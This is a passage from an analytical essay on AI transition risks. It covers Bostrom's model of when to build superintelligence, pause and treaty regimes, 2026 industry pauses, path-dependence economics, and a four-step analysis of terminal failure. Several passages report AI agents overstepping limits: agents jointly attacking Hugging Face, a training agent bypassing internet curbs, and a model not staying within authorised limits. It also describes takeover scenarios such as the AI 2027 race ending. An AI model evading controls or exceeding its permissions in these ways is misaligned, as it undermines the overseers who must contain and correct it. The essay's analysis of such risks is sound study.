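Bostrom thinks safety research will become much more productive once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the actual system and use its help. In one version of his model, research first reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then at 25% a year for another year. The rate then falls to 5% for five years, and to 2% after that.

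The two fast periods together cut the risk almost in half. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause in this version is 1.3 years, the combined length of those periods. If AGI were otherwise five years away and developers could hurry, the best plan would be to skip that wait and still pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice largely follows from his assumption about when research will be productive, which nobody can yet check.

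In another version, the developers don't know how dangerous their system is, so they test it repeatedly. A system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe has a 20% chance of failing each test. The tests can identify a very dangerous system, but they rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it fails, rather than choosing a launch date in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. Testing helps only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

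The best date also differs from person to person. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst off usually favours speed. Better medicine would favour delay. If anti-ageing treatments cut age-related decline by 90%, waiting 50 years would carry a smaller risk of death than waiting 10 years does now. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such treatments are without superintelligence, although they could change his answer by decades.

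### Objections to the surgery comparison

The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the paper considers only people now alive, and mostly their well-being. Many people also want humanity to continue, and they would reject a large chance of extinction no matter how long they themselves might live. He also criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. Haggstrom thinks builders of superintelligence should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population, though he would not require everyone to agree.

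A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what the same reasoning would have meant for earlier generations. Under the simplest model, any of them should have accepted a 3% chance of living 1,400 years and a 97% chance of extinction, and we would then almost certainly not exist. Bostrom also notes that his risk figure could stand for the share of people expected to die. On that reading, killing 97% of humanity would be justified under the model if the remaining 3% lived for 1,400 years, because this would raise average life expectancy to 42 years. Many people would still call it mass murder.

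Another commenter defended the focus on living people, citing a survey in which participants who were asked plainly did not find human extinction uniquely bad. The commenter also pointed to falling birth rates, but these are weak evidence because people can have few children and still want humanity to survive. The survey, however, suggests that Bostrom's critics can't assume most people share their concern for distant generations.

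Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider this the correct moral view overall. He thinks it could be one of several views weighed in a sensible decision, and the paper says it doesn't support any particular policy by itself. Readers can easily miss these caveats. Clark (2026), for example, headed his summary in *Import AI 445* "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Clark co-founded Anthropic, so the paper's readers include at least one person with influence over the pace of AI.

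Given these objections, the model isn't enough to settle the question, but the deaths during a delay still matter. Anyone who wants a 20-year pause has to accept that more than a billion people would die during it at the present rate, and that an earlier success might have saved some of them.

### How a slowdown could fail for good

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of pause. A leading company can use its lead for extra safety work. Such a pause ends when a competitor catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent, but he notes that current leads last only a few months. A government can impose a moratorium, which could last longer but might exempt the army and push AI development into secret military projects. Finally, countries can agree on an international ban. If it were tightly enforced, development could not continue anywhere, so this pause is the most likely to become permanent.

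A temporary ban could become permanent stagnation without anyone intending it. Suppose the people in charge are always healthy, middle-aged and likely to gain from waiting another few decades. Once those decades have passed, a new group is in charge with its own reasons to wait. Bostrom thinks competition would probably end such a cycle, but a worldwide ban removes the competition. If development never restarted, policy would have caused a crunch. He notes that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban of unlimited duration, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

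The authority that enforces a ban could also outlast its purpose. At first, inspectors might need to watch only a few large data centres. But if better algorithms cut the number of chips needed for the same training by two-thirds each year, a system that now takes 100,000 chips would take about 1,200 after four years and 15 after eight. Inspectors would then have to search ordinary offices, or the authority would have to suppress research on algorithms. Progress might be slower under a ban, but any progress would widen the search. An authority with such powers could use AI to make itself permanent, as any other world government could.

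With weaker enforcement, the main danger comes from whoever is least careful. Bostrom warned in 2002 that even if most countries banned a dangerous technology, some less scrupulous ones might go ahead. If five countries could each build it and each had a 90% chance of obeying a ban, the chance that all five would obey is only 59%. The work might then continue only in secret projects or in the least cooperative states. Bostrom argued that if a state's refusal to regulate would probably lead to an existential catastrophe, other states should be ready to attack it first. Applied to superintelligence, that policy could start a war between nuclear powers over a danger whose size is disputed.

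Tighter enforcement makes cheating harder, but it also makes it harder to lift a mistaken ban or remove a bad authority.

MacAskill is more hopeful about cooperation between the United States and China. In Forethought's essay, he argues that leaders who already hold power have little reason to want an economy that doubles every six months, because they might lose that power. If either country cheated, the other would probably find out before long and could respond. This makes cooperation easier than if each country had to decide once, without knowing what the other would do. Countries could start with limits that inspectors can check, such as a maximum number of new chips or power stations a year.

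Software is harder to limit, and fast progress would leave less time to respond to cheating. If ability doubled every month, a country that hid its cheating for half a year would be far ahead by the time its rival found out. MacAskill also suggests giving one country or coalition a secure lead so that it can slow down without being overtaken. This would reduce the pressure to race but bring back the danger that one group gains power over everyone else.

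### What people tried in 2026

Anthropic had weakened one of the main voluntary commitments before the year's most serious incidents. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported in February that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

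In July, AI industry employees published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter can put pressure on employers and governments, but it doesn't oblige any company to slow down.

The first large pauses followed the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company suspended some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said that the company had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Each company decided by itself when to stop and resume. The pauses were also short by the standards of Bostrom's model. Even at the fastest rate in his example, two weeks of safety research would reduce a 20% risk only to about 19%.

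On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reported that Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators and that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators can reveal how fast a company is developing AI, but neither company agreed to limit its pace. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

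Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported that on 20 September an agent in training had got around a restriction on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI, which had paused training not long before, stopped that run and said it would again pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. OpenAI would decide for itself when it was confident enough in better safeguards to resume training. It also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving a release protects customers but doesn't stop a company from using the model in its own research.

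Governments committed to even less. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported on 25 September that the two countries would hold talks and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel could help prevent a misunderstanding, and the talks could lead to a treaty, but the agreement set no limit on training or chips.

Four days later President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) described its provisions for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it was voluntary and no court could enforce it. It covered how companies supervise their work and let them decide how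 fast to develop AI. Days earlier, Trump had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

None of these measures legally required a company or a country to train AI more slowly. In November Christiano, who favours slowing down, thought development was unlikely to slow soon. METR's report that month found that progress at Anthropic had sped up despite the August pause. The pause may have slowed progress, but not enough to reverse the trend.

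## What the cases share, and how far early events fix the outcome

The eight cases, which include a treaty, a coup and a slow fall in wages, have little in common at the start but look more alike when people lose the ability to change course. This usually happens before the worst harm, because an AI system, a ruler or an inspectorate can hold decisive power for years before misusing it.

| Case | What starts it | How long it takes | Who ends up with power | Class of failure | Last point at which people could reverse it | Sign that it is under way |
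|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One project pulls far ahead | AI takes over most AI research at one company or state | Days to years | The leading AI, or whoever controls it | Bang or shriek | Before the leader can defeat everyone else together | One developer's lead grows with each new model |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | A company uses each model to build the next | About five years | An AI built by two misaligned AIs | Bang | About December 2027 in the story | AI systems jointly evade their developers' controls |
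| Emulated brains | Someone can copy a skilled worker cheaply | Months to a few years | Owners of hardware, or copies of one loyal worker | Shriek | Before emulations control the courts and police | Wages fall towards the cost of running a computer |
| Evolution | Minds that can copy and redesign themselves compete freely | Thousands of generations | The fastest-growing lineages | Whimper | Before those lineages become a majority or launch fast probes | Minds that give up leisure gain in numbers |
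| Gradual disempowerment | Firms and governments replace staff with AI | Years to decades | Automated institutions and their owners | Whimper | While institutions still need people's work | Labour's share of tax revenue falls and governments respond less to citizens |
| AI-backed coup | A leader gets AI that can replace soldiers and officials | A quick seizure, then decades of entrenchment | One person or a small group | Shriek, or crunch if the regime stops progress | The regime's first years | Military AI takes orders from one person |
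| Handover | Voters, officials or developers let AI govern | One decision, or stages over years | The AI government | Shriek | Before the AI commands the army and police | People approve AI decisions they can't check |
| Paced transition | Governments restrict AI development | Months to centuries | The body that enforces the limits | Crunch | While states can still lift the restrictions | The end date keeps moving and inspectors keep gaining powers |

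The times are rough estimates, and most of the signs are inferred from the mechanism. The sign for *AI 2027* has already appeared in a mild form, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together in July 2026, but that doesn't mean the rest of the story will follow. Other signs might come too late to help. In the evolutionary case, for example, the fast growers are still a tiny minority halfway through.

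### Which cases exclude one another

Some of the cases require incompatible early events. Hanson's economy needs emulation to arrive before human-level AI, whereas *AI 2027* needs human-level AI to arrive first. Bostrom's evolutionary whimper needs many independent populations that compete for thousands of generations. A project or dictator that took over the world would prevent this competition while it kept control, but the competition could begin later if that control ended.

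Other cases can follow one another. Gradual disempowerment could end in a coup, for example, because AI would already be doing the work of the soldiers and officials who might have refused to take part. If that AI then turned on the coup's leader, that would be an AI takeover. A global ban on advanced AI could turn into a dictatorship run by its inspectors, or it could fail and leave one secret project far ahead of everyone else.

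Several of the cases occur within about three years in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. One project pulls ahead and pauses, a committee gains control of the project's AI, and a machine enforces a treaty that nobody can cancel.

Because the cases overlap, adding up their probabilities counts some futures twice. Suppose, for illustration, that gradual disempowerment has a 20% chance and a coup a 10% chance, and that half of the coups would follow disempowerment. The chance of at least one is then 25%, not 30%. Preventing disempowerment might also prevent up to half of the coups.

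### Increasing returns and small events

In several cases, a slightly different start would put someone else in power. Economists have studied how small early events can have similar effects in markets. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Each side becomes more attractive as more drivers choose it. A chance event as small as a dog running into the road at the right moment might put one side far enough ahead that everybody else joins it.

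W. Brian Arthur, an economist then at Stanford, was describing increasing returns, which exist when an option gets better as more people take it. He drew four conclusions about such markets:

- The worse option can win even if everyone chooses rationally.
- Small incentives won't reverse the result once one option is well ahead.
- Nobody can predict the winner just from knowing what people want and what each option costs.
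- Early accidents don't average out over time.

Arthur's formal model has two technologies and two types of buyer, and each type naturally prefers a different technology. Buyers arrive in random order. Suppose that each sale makes a technology worth $1 more to every later buyer, and that each buyer's initial preference is worth $9.50. When one technology is ten sales ahead, even people who would have preferred the other one buy it, and the lead can only grow. From an even start, it takes 100 sales on average for one technology to get ten ahead. If a technology is four sales ahead, its chance of winning is (10 + 4)/20, or 70%.

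With diminishing returns, a technology that gets ahead becomes less attractive, so buyers turn to its rival and market shares settle at a predictable level.

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) added that expectations can make lock-in more likely, since buyers who expect a technology to win have another reason to choose it. Something similar could happen in an AI race if investors, engineers and allies all move to the project they expect to win.

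Lock-in of this kind need not last forever. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on one day in September 1967. No driver could have done this alone, but the government could make everyone switch at once. Lock-in would be far harder to escape if the government itself were what people wanted to change.

### The keyboard dispute

In 1985 the economic historian Paul David gave the idea its best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard. The layout dates from the 1870s, and by David's account its designers were trying to stop type bars from jamming. Typists then learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. It remained in use long after jamming stopped being a problem. David cited wartime US Navy tests in which typists retrained on August Dvorak's rival layout and became so much faster that the retraining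 paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, also economists, attacked this account in 1990. They found that the Navy had run its tests badly and that Dvorak, who held the patent on his layout, had probably taken part in them. A government study in 1956 found that QWERTY typists improved at least as much from extra practice as from switching to Dvorak's layout. Liebowitz and Margolis also thought the story made little economic sense, because if retraining paid for itself in ten days, any large office could have retrained its own typists and kept the profit. In their view, lock-in matters to economists only when people know of a better option, could switch to it at a reasonable cost, and still don't. They doubted that anyone had found a clear example.

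VHS videocassettes could record for longer than Betamax ones, which many customers cared about more than picture quality. But the older account, in which inferior products won, remains popular. IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued Arthur's working paper, presents both VHS and QWERTY this way.

Liebowitz and Margolis make the stronger case when they argue that QWERTY does little harm. But an accident can still decide which of two about equally good keyboards the world uses. Their argument also assumes that somebody is free to switch and would profit from it, as an office manager in 1950 was free to buy different typewriters. The subjects of a dictator with loyal machine soldiers couldn't replace their government, however much they would gain. The keyboard dispute therefore gives little reason to worry less about political lock-in.

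Railways are closer to the political cases. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, explains that a railway gains more from a track gauge when more of its neighbours use it. Jedlička describes how Britain and the United States each settled on one. Parliament ended Britain's "gauge war" with an Act in 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before its Civil War, and the Union's victory helped one of them become the standard. A law and a war are not small events, so people with power can also choose what everyone else gets locked into.

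### How much the first draw settles

The Pólya urn, a simple mathematical model, shows how much influence early accidents can have. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. Each red draw makes later red draws more likely.

The share of red balls gradually settles down, but it can settle anywhere. Before the first draw, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, which gives a variance of 1/12. After *n* draws, the number of red balls is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to *n* + 1, and the current red share is the best forecast of the final one. The variance of that forecast is

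*n* ÷ [12(*n* + 2)].

Dividing by the original 1/12 gives the fraction of the variance that the first *n* draws settle on average:

*n* ÷ (*n* + 2).

The first draw settles a third of the original variance, the second brings the total to half, and eight draws settle 80%. The figures after the first draw are averages, because the amount settled depends on which colours are drawn. If the first two balls drawn are the same colour, 45% of the variance remains, and if they differ, 60% remains. The hundred-and-first draw settles only about 0.02%, although it follows the same rule as the first.

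If MacAskill is right that this century will settle about a third of the variance in the value of the future, the century matters as much as the first draw from this urn. But the first event matters much less in other models with the same kind of feedback. The table compares this urn with one that starts with more balls and with the example of the two technologies.

| Draws or sales so far | Variance settled, urn starting with 1 ball of each colour | Urn starting with 100 of each | Two competing technologies |
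|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.5% | 1% |
| 2 | 50% | 1% | 2% |
| 8 | 80% | 4% | 8% |
| 10 | 83% | 5% | 10% |

The fuller urn needs 100 draws to settle a third of its variance, because one more ball hardly changes the mixture. In the market for two technologies, chance fully decides the winner, but no single early sale has much effect. A future can therefore depend heavily on accidents even if the first one matters little.

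Which model fits the transition depends on how much history has already accumulated. Long-established states, laws and religions resemble the full urn, and one election or invention rarely changes them much. A new population of minds would be closer to the urn with two balls, particularly if developers build each generation by copying or imitating the last. Jedlička calls early technical and governance choices that leave lasting traces in later models "foundational imprints". Developers can still retrain models and change their rules, so these imprints are much less permanent today than the balls in the urn, which nobody removes.

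### Competition as the judge

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, defended a rival view in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Historians of technology often use "determinism" as an insult for the belief that technology shapes society according to its own logic. Many of them prefer to study the choices of inventors, firms and users, and they find many points where events could have gone differently. Dafoe argued that both views can be right at different scales. Individual choices explain much about a single machine over a decade, but over centuries and across many societies, military and economic competition eliminates groups whose choices put them at a disadvantage, so the survivors come to resemble one another.

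In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Dafoe argued that competition forces people to adopt technology. If one group gains an advantage from a technology, its rivals must eventually adopt it too or lose resources to that group. He was responding to critics of determinism, who say that technology only opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. Dafoe also thinks many claims of path-dependence in technology are "probably overstated".

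Japan is an example of this mechanism. Its rulers kept most foreigners out for more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853 and forced them to open the country. Within a few decades, Japan had built railways, factories and a modern navy. The spread of farming may be another example. Dafoe cites evidence that farming made the typical person less healthy for thousands of years, yet farmers spread across most of the world.

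He also points out that Germany and Japan returned to their pre-war growth paths soon after the Second World War. Their governments did not return to what they had been. West Germany and Japan became lasting democracies after foreign armies occupied them. East Germany became a communist state because the Soviet army occupied it in 1945, and that state lasted about forty years before collapsing beside a much richer neighbour. Competition seems to have strongly affected how productive these countries became, but it affected their political systems more slowly and less reliably.

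Selection also doesn't settle differences that don't affect success. A country gains a lot if all its drivers use the same side of the road, but it hardly matters which side. The same could be true of values. If Shulman is right that patient agents can expand equally fast whatever they ultimately want, competition won't favor kind ones over cruel ones, and the outcome would depend on which agents were there at the start.

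Where one option does grow faster, its starting share affects only the date of its takeover. In the earlier example of two lineages that grow by 3% and 2% per period, a starting share ten times as large moves the faster one's takeover from period 708 to about period 471.

### Sorting the cases

In Hanson's emulation economy, Bostrom's evolutionary scenario and gradual disempowerment, competition mostly determines the outcome. A wiser leader would make little difference in these cases unless they could change the rules for everyone.

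Early events matter much more in the case of a runaway project, because a lead of a few months could decide who governs the world. The same is true of coups, where the result depends on who commands the machines and what that person wants. *AI 2027* is the most extreme example, since one committee vote determines whether its story ends in extinction or survival.

But who leads matters only if the leader can control its AI. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, expects the race to end in much the same disaster whichever company or country wins. Someone who thinks alignment is feasible but easy to neglect will expect individual decisions to matter more.

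Supporters of a handover disagree about whether people can control it. Sutton says competition will bring about succession regardless of what anyone wants, while Faggella hopes governments can choose a worthy successor. The case for a paced transition depends on people being able to hold back competition, at least for a while. Dafoe's mechanism helps explain why companies' voluntary pauses in 2026 were so short, and why those who want a longer pause usually ask for a treaty.

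Dafoe's argument partly answers Jedlička's objection that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance. Protest can stop one factory from automating, but its owner may then lose customers to an automated rival elsewhere. Protest is more effective if it blocks automation in all competing factories, or if the law keeps out goods from places that allowed it.

Competition also has to continue for selection to work. If one actor gains control of the world, no outside rival can punish its mistakes or replace it with something fitter. Its accidental features, such as a ruler's religion or a flaw in an AI's training, could last as long as the regime does. The two views of history can therefore both be right about the same transition. Competition could drive every major power to build advanced AI, and a small event could then decide which of them gains control of the world.

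### From keyboards to the long-run future

Economists usually study path-dependence over decades. In 2013, the philosopher Nick Beckstead extended the idea to the whole future with the term "trajectory change", which covers any lasting shift in how the world develops. Examples range from losing a species of dolphin that people love to preventing an existential catastrophe.

Beckstead was replying to people who thought that anyone concerned with the far future should work only on existential risk. He suggested ways the future could be somewhat worse without a catastrophe. For instance, a young civilisation might divide resources according to wealth, leaving less for people who would have used them well. Or it might adopt a constitution with an unfair clause and never reach the large majority needed to repeal it.

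*Past and Future Trajectory Changes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives three conditions for a trajectory change. The effect must last extremely long, it must not be something that would have happened anyway, and it must matter morally. QWERTY has lasted about 150 years, which is very short for a civilisation, and it has little moral importance. Discovering a medicine one year early saves lives but fails the second condition, unless those lives alter something that lasts. Dafoe's view is strongest on this second condition, because if competition would soon have produced the same result, whoever produced it first did not change the trajectory.

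The requirement to last is very demanding. Suppose civilisation survives for a million years. A reform that made each year 1% better would do as much good as lowering the risk of immediate extinction by about one percentage point. If the reform's effect instead halved every thousand years, its total benefit would equal that of about 1,443 years at full strength, which is roughly 700 times less.

Critics of Beckstead's idea replied that nearly all effects fade like this. Posthumans could change any language, law or custom they disliked, but they could never undo extinction. Beckstead accepted that later generations would probably find and repair most flaws, as long as they had good values and were roughly on the right track. That condition is demanding, because a change in values can remove the wish to reverse it, as Sahoo fears may happen with culture.

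In *Shaping Humanity's Longterm Trajectory*, Toby Ord describes another way an early action can have a lasting effect. If society could settle into several different long-run equilibria, the action may decide which one it reaches. A small action is then enough, but only near the point where the paths divide. The same action later would have no lasting effect, because society would return to the equilibrium it had already reached.

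Beckstead expected that small improvements to the trajectory would be hard to plan in detail, so he favoured broad efforts to improve education, science and political institutions. His advice makes most sense if many unpredictable events will shape the future. If a few events, such as the first superintelligence or the first claims in space, will shape most of it, preparing for those events could achieve more.

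### What "terminal" requires

A trajectory change can be small or even welcome, but civilisation can't recover from a terminal failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 8 October 2026) breaks the usual argument for such a failure into four steps: something goes wrong, the harm spreads, the barriers that should contain it fail, and people lose every realistic means of recovery. Each step needs its own evidence. The claim that a failure can spread is much weaker than the claim that humanity could never recover from it.

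Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose a serious first failure has a 90% chance of happening. If it happens, there is a 50% chance that it spreads widely, then a 30% chance that the barriers fail, and finally a 10% chance that recovery is impossible. The chance of a terminal failure is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 ≈ 1.4%.

If the first failure were proven certain, the total would rise only to 1.5%. If the chance that recovery is impossible were 50% instead of 10%, the total would be almost 7%. People can therefore gather ever better evidence about the first failure and still know almost nothing about the chance that recovery is impossible, which is the most important number.

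Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities of their own, but they do explain how to combine them. Let *C* be a global catastrophe caused by AI, *E* a permanent loss, and *Q* the chance of avoiding *E* if *C* happens. Then

P(*E*) = P(*C*)(1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*).

The last term covers outcomes such as gradual disempowerment, which could become permanent without any sudden disaster. A model that includes only catastrophes omits this term.

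Safety also can't be judged by *Q* alone. Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, made up of 9 percentage points for catastrophes that people would recover from and 1 for those they wouldn't. *Q* is then 90%. If a new safety measure cuts those figures to 1.5 and 0.5 points, the chance of a permanent loss halves, but *Q* falls to 75% because the measure mainly prevents recoverable catastrophes.

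Sienicki and Sienicki count three outcomes as permanent losses: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. They assume that the extinction of biological humans would end humanity's prospects, and accept that anyone who thinks successors could carry on those prospects would have to revise the scheme. A happy civilisation of emulations with no biological humans would be a catastrophe under the unrevised scheme, but not necessarily under Bostrom's 2013 definition.

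### The test applied to an AI takeover

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the chain of events starts when an AI learns to pursue the wrong goal. The Hugging Face attack is fairly strong evidence that something like this can happen.

The attack also suggests that such behaviour can spread from one agent to others. But these agents were running in the same evaluation, and it would be a much larger step for the behaviour to spread through armies, power companies and ministries. Sienicki and Sienicki cite models of connected networks in which one network's failure brings down another. Whether that would happen in real infrastructure depends on which services rely on each other and what backups they have.

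The evidence on barriers is mixed. OpenAI's agents got past one barrier in July and another in September, but people contained both incidents. Neither involved an AI that could defeat every human response.

There is no comparable evidence that humanity would lose the ability to recover. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that people live in many places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so even a disaster that destroyed major institutions would need some further mechanism to kill all the survivors. *AI 2027* describes such a mechanism, biological weapons and a robot economy, but only in a story. A takeover that left people alive but permanently powerless would not need such weapons, but the AI would still have to keep people from regaining control.

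### The test applied to gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment fits the four links less well. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a separate route for it, in which the first failure can be a series of sensible decisions.

The transfer of work to AI has clearly begun in some places, including AI research at Anthropic. This is evidence that companies will delegate demanding work, but not that humans are losing control of companies.

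It is harder to show that when people lose influence at work, they lose it in government and culture as a result. The evidence from the history of oil and diamond states is mixed. Elections, strikes and courts are the barriers to this further loss, and no country has yet tested them against AI that can do most people's jobs.

We again have the least evidence about recovery. Every past society has needed human labour, so we have no historical evidence about whether people could win back power in a society that didn't. One practical obstacle, described by Sienicki and Sienicki, is that an organisation may keep the legal right to switch off its AI but have no other way to provide an essential service. Keeping human skills and independent backups would reduce that danger.

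In both cases, the step that would make the failure permanent has the least evidence. A permanent loss may have gone unobserved because it is unlikely or because the conditions for it have never existed, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that the step is improbable. Direct proof would come too late to help, as Bostrom argued in 2002. Even a long failure to recover wouldn't prove that the loss was permanent, since East Germany had been a dictatorship for decades in 1988 and the regime collapsed the next year.

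Researchers can study smaller parts of the problem before then. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring how often people detect dangerous behaviour while they can still respond, how often the response works, and how well essential services recover after a disruption. A ministry could switch off its AI systems for a week and see which services its staff can still run. A successful drill wouldn't prove that a whole country could take back control, but a ministry that did worse each year would be losing one of its means of recovery.
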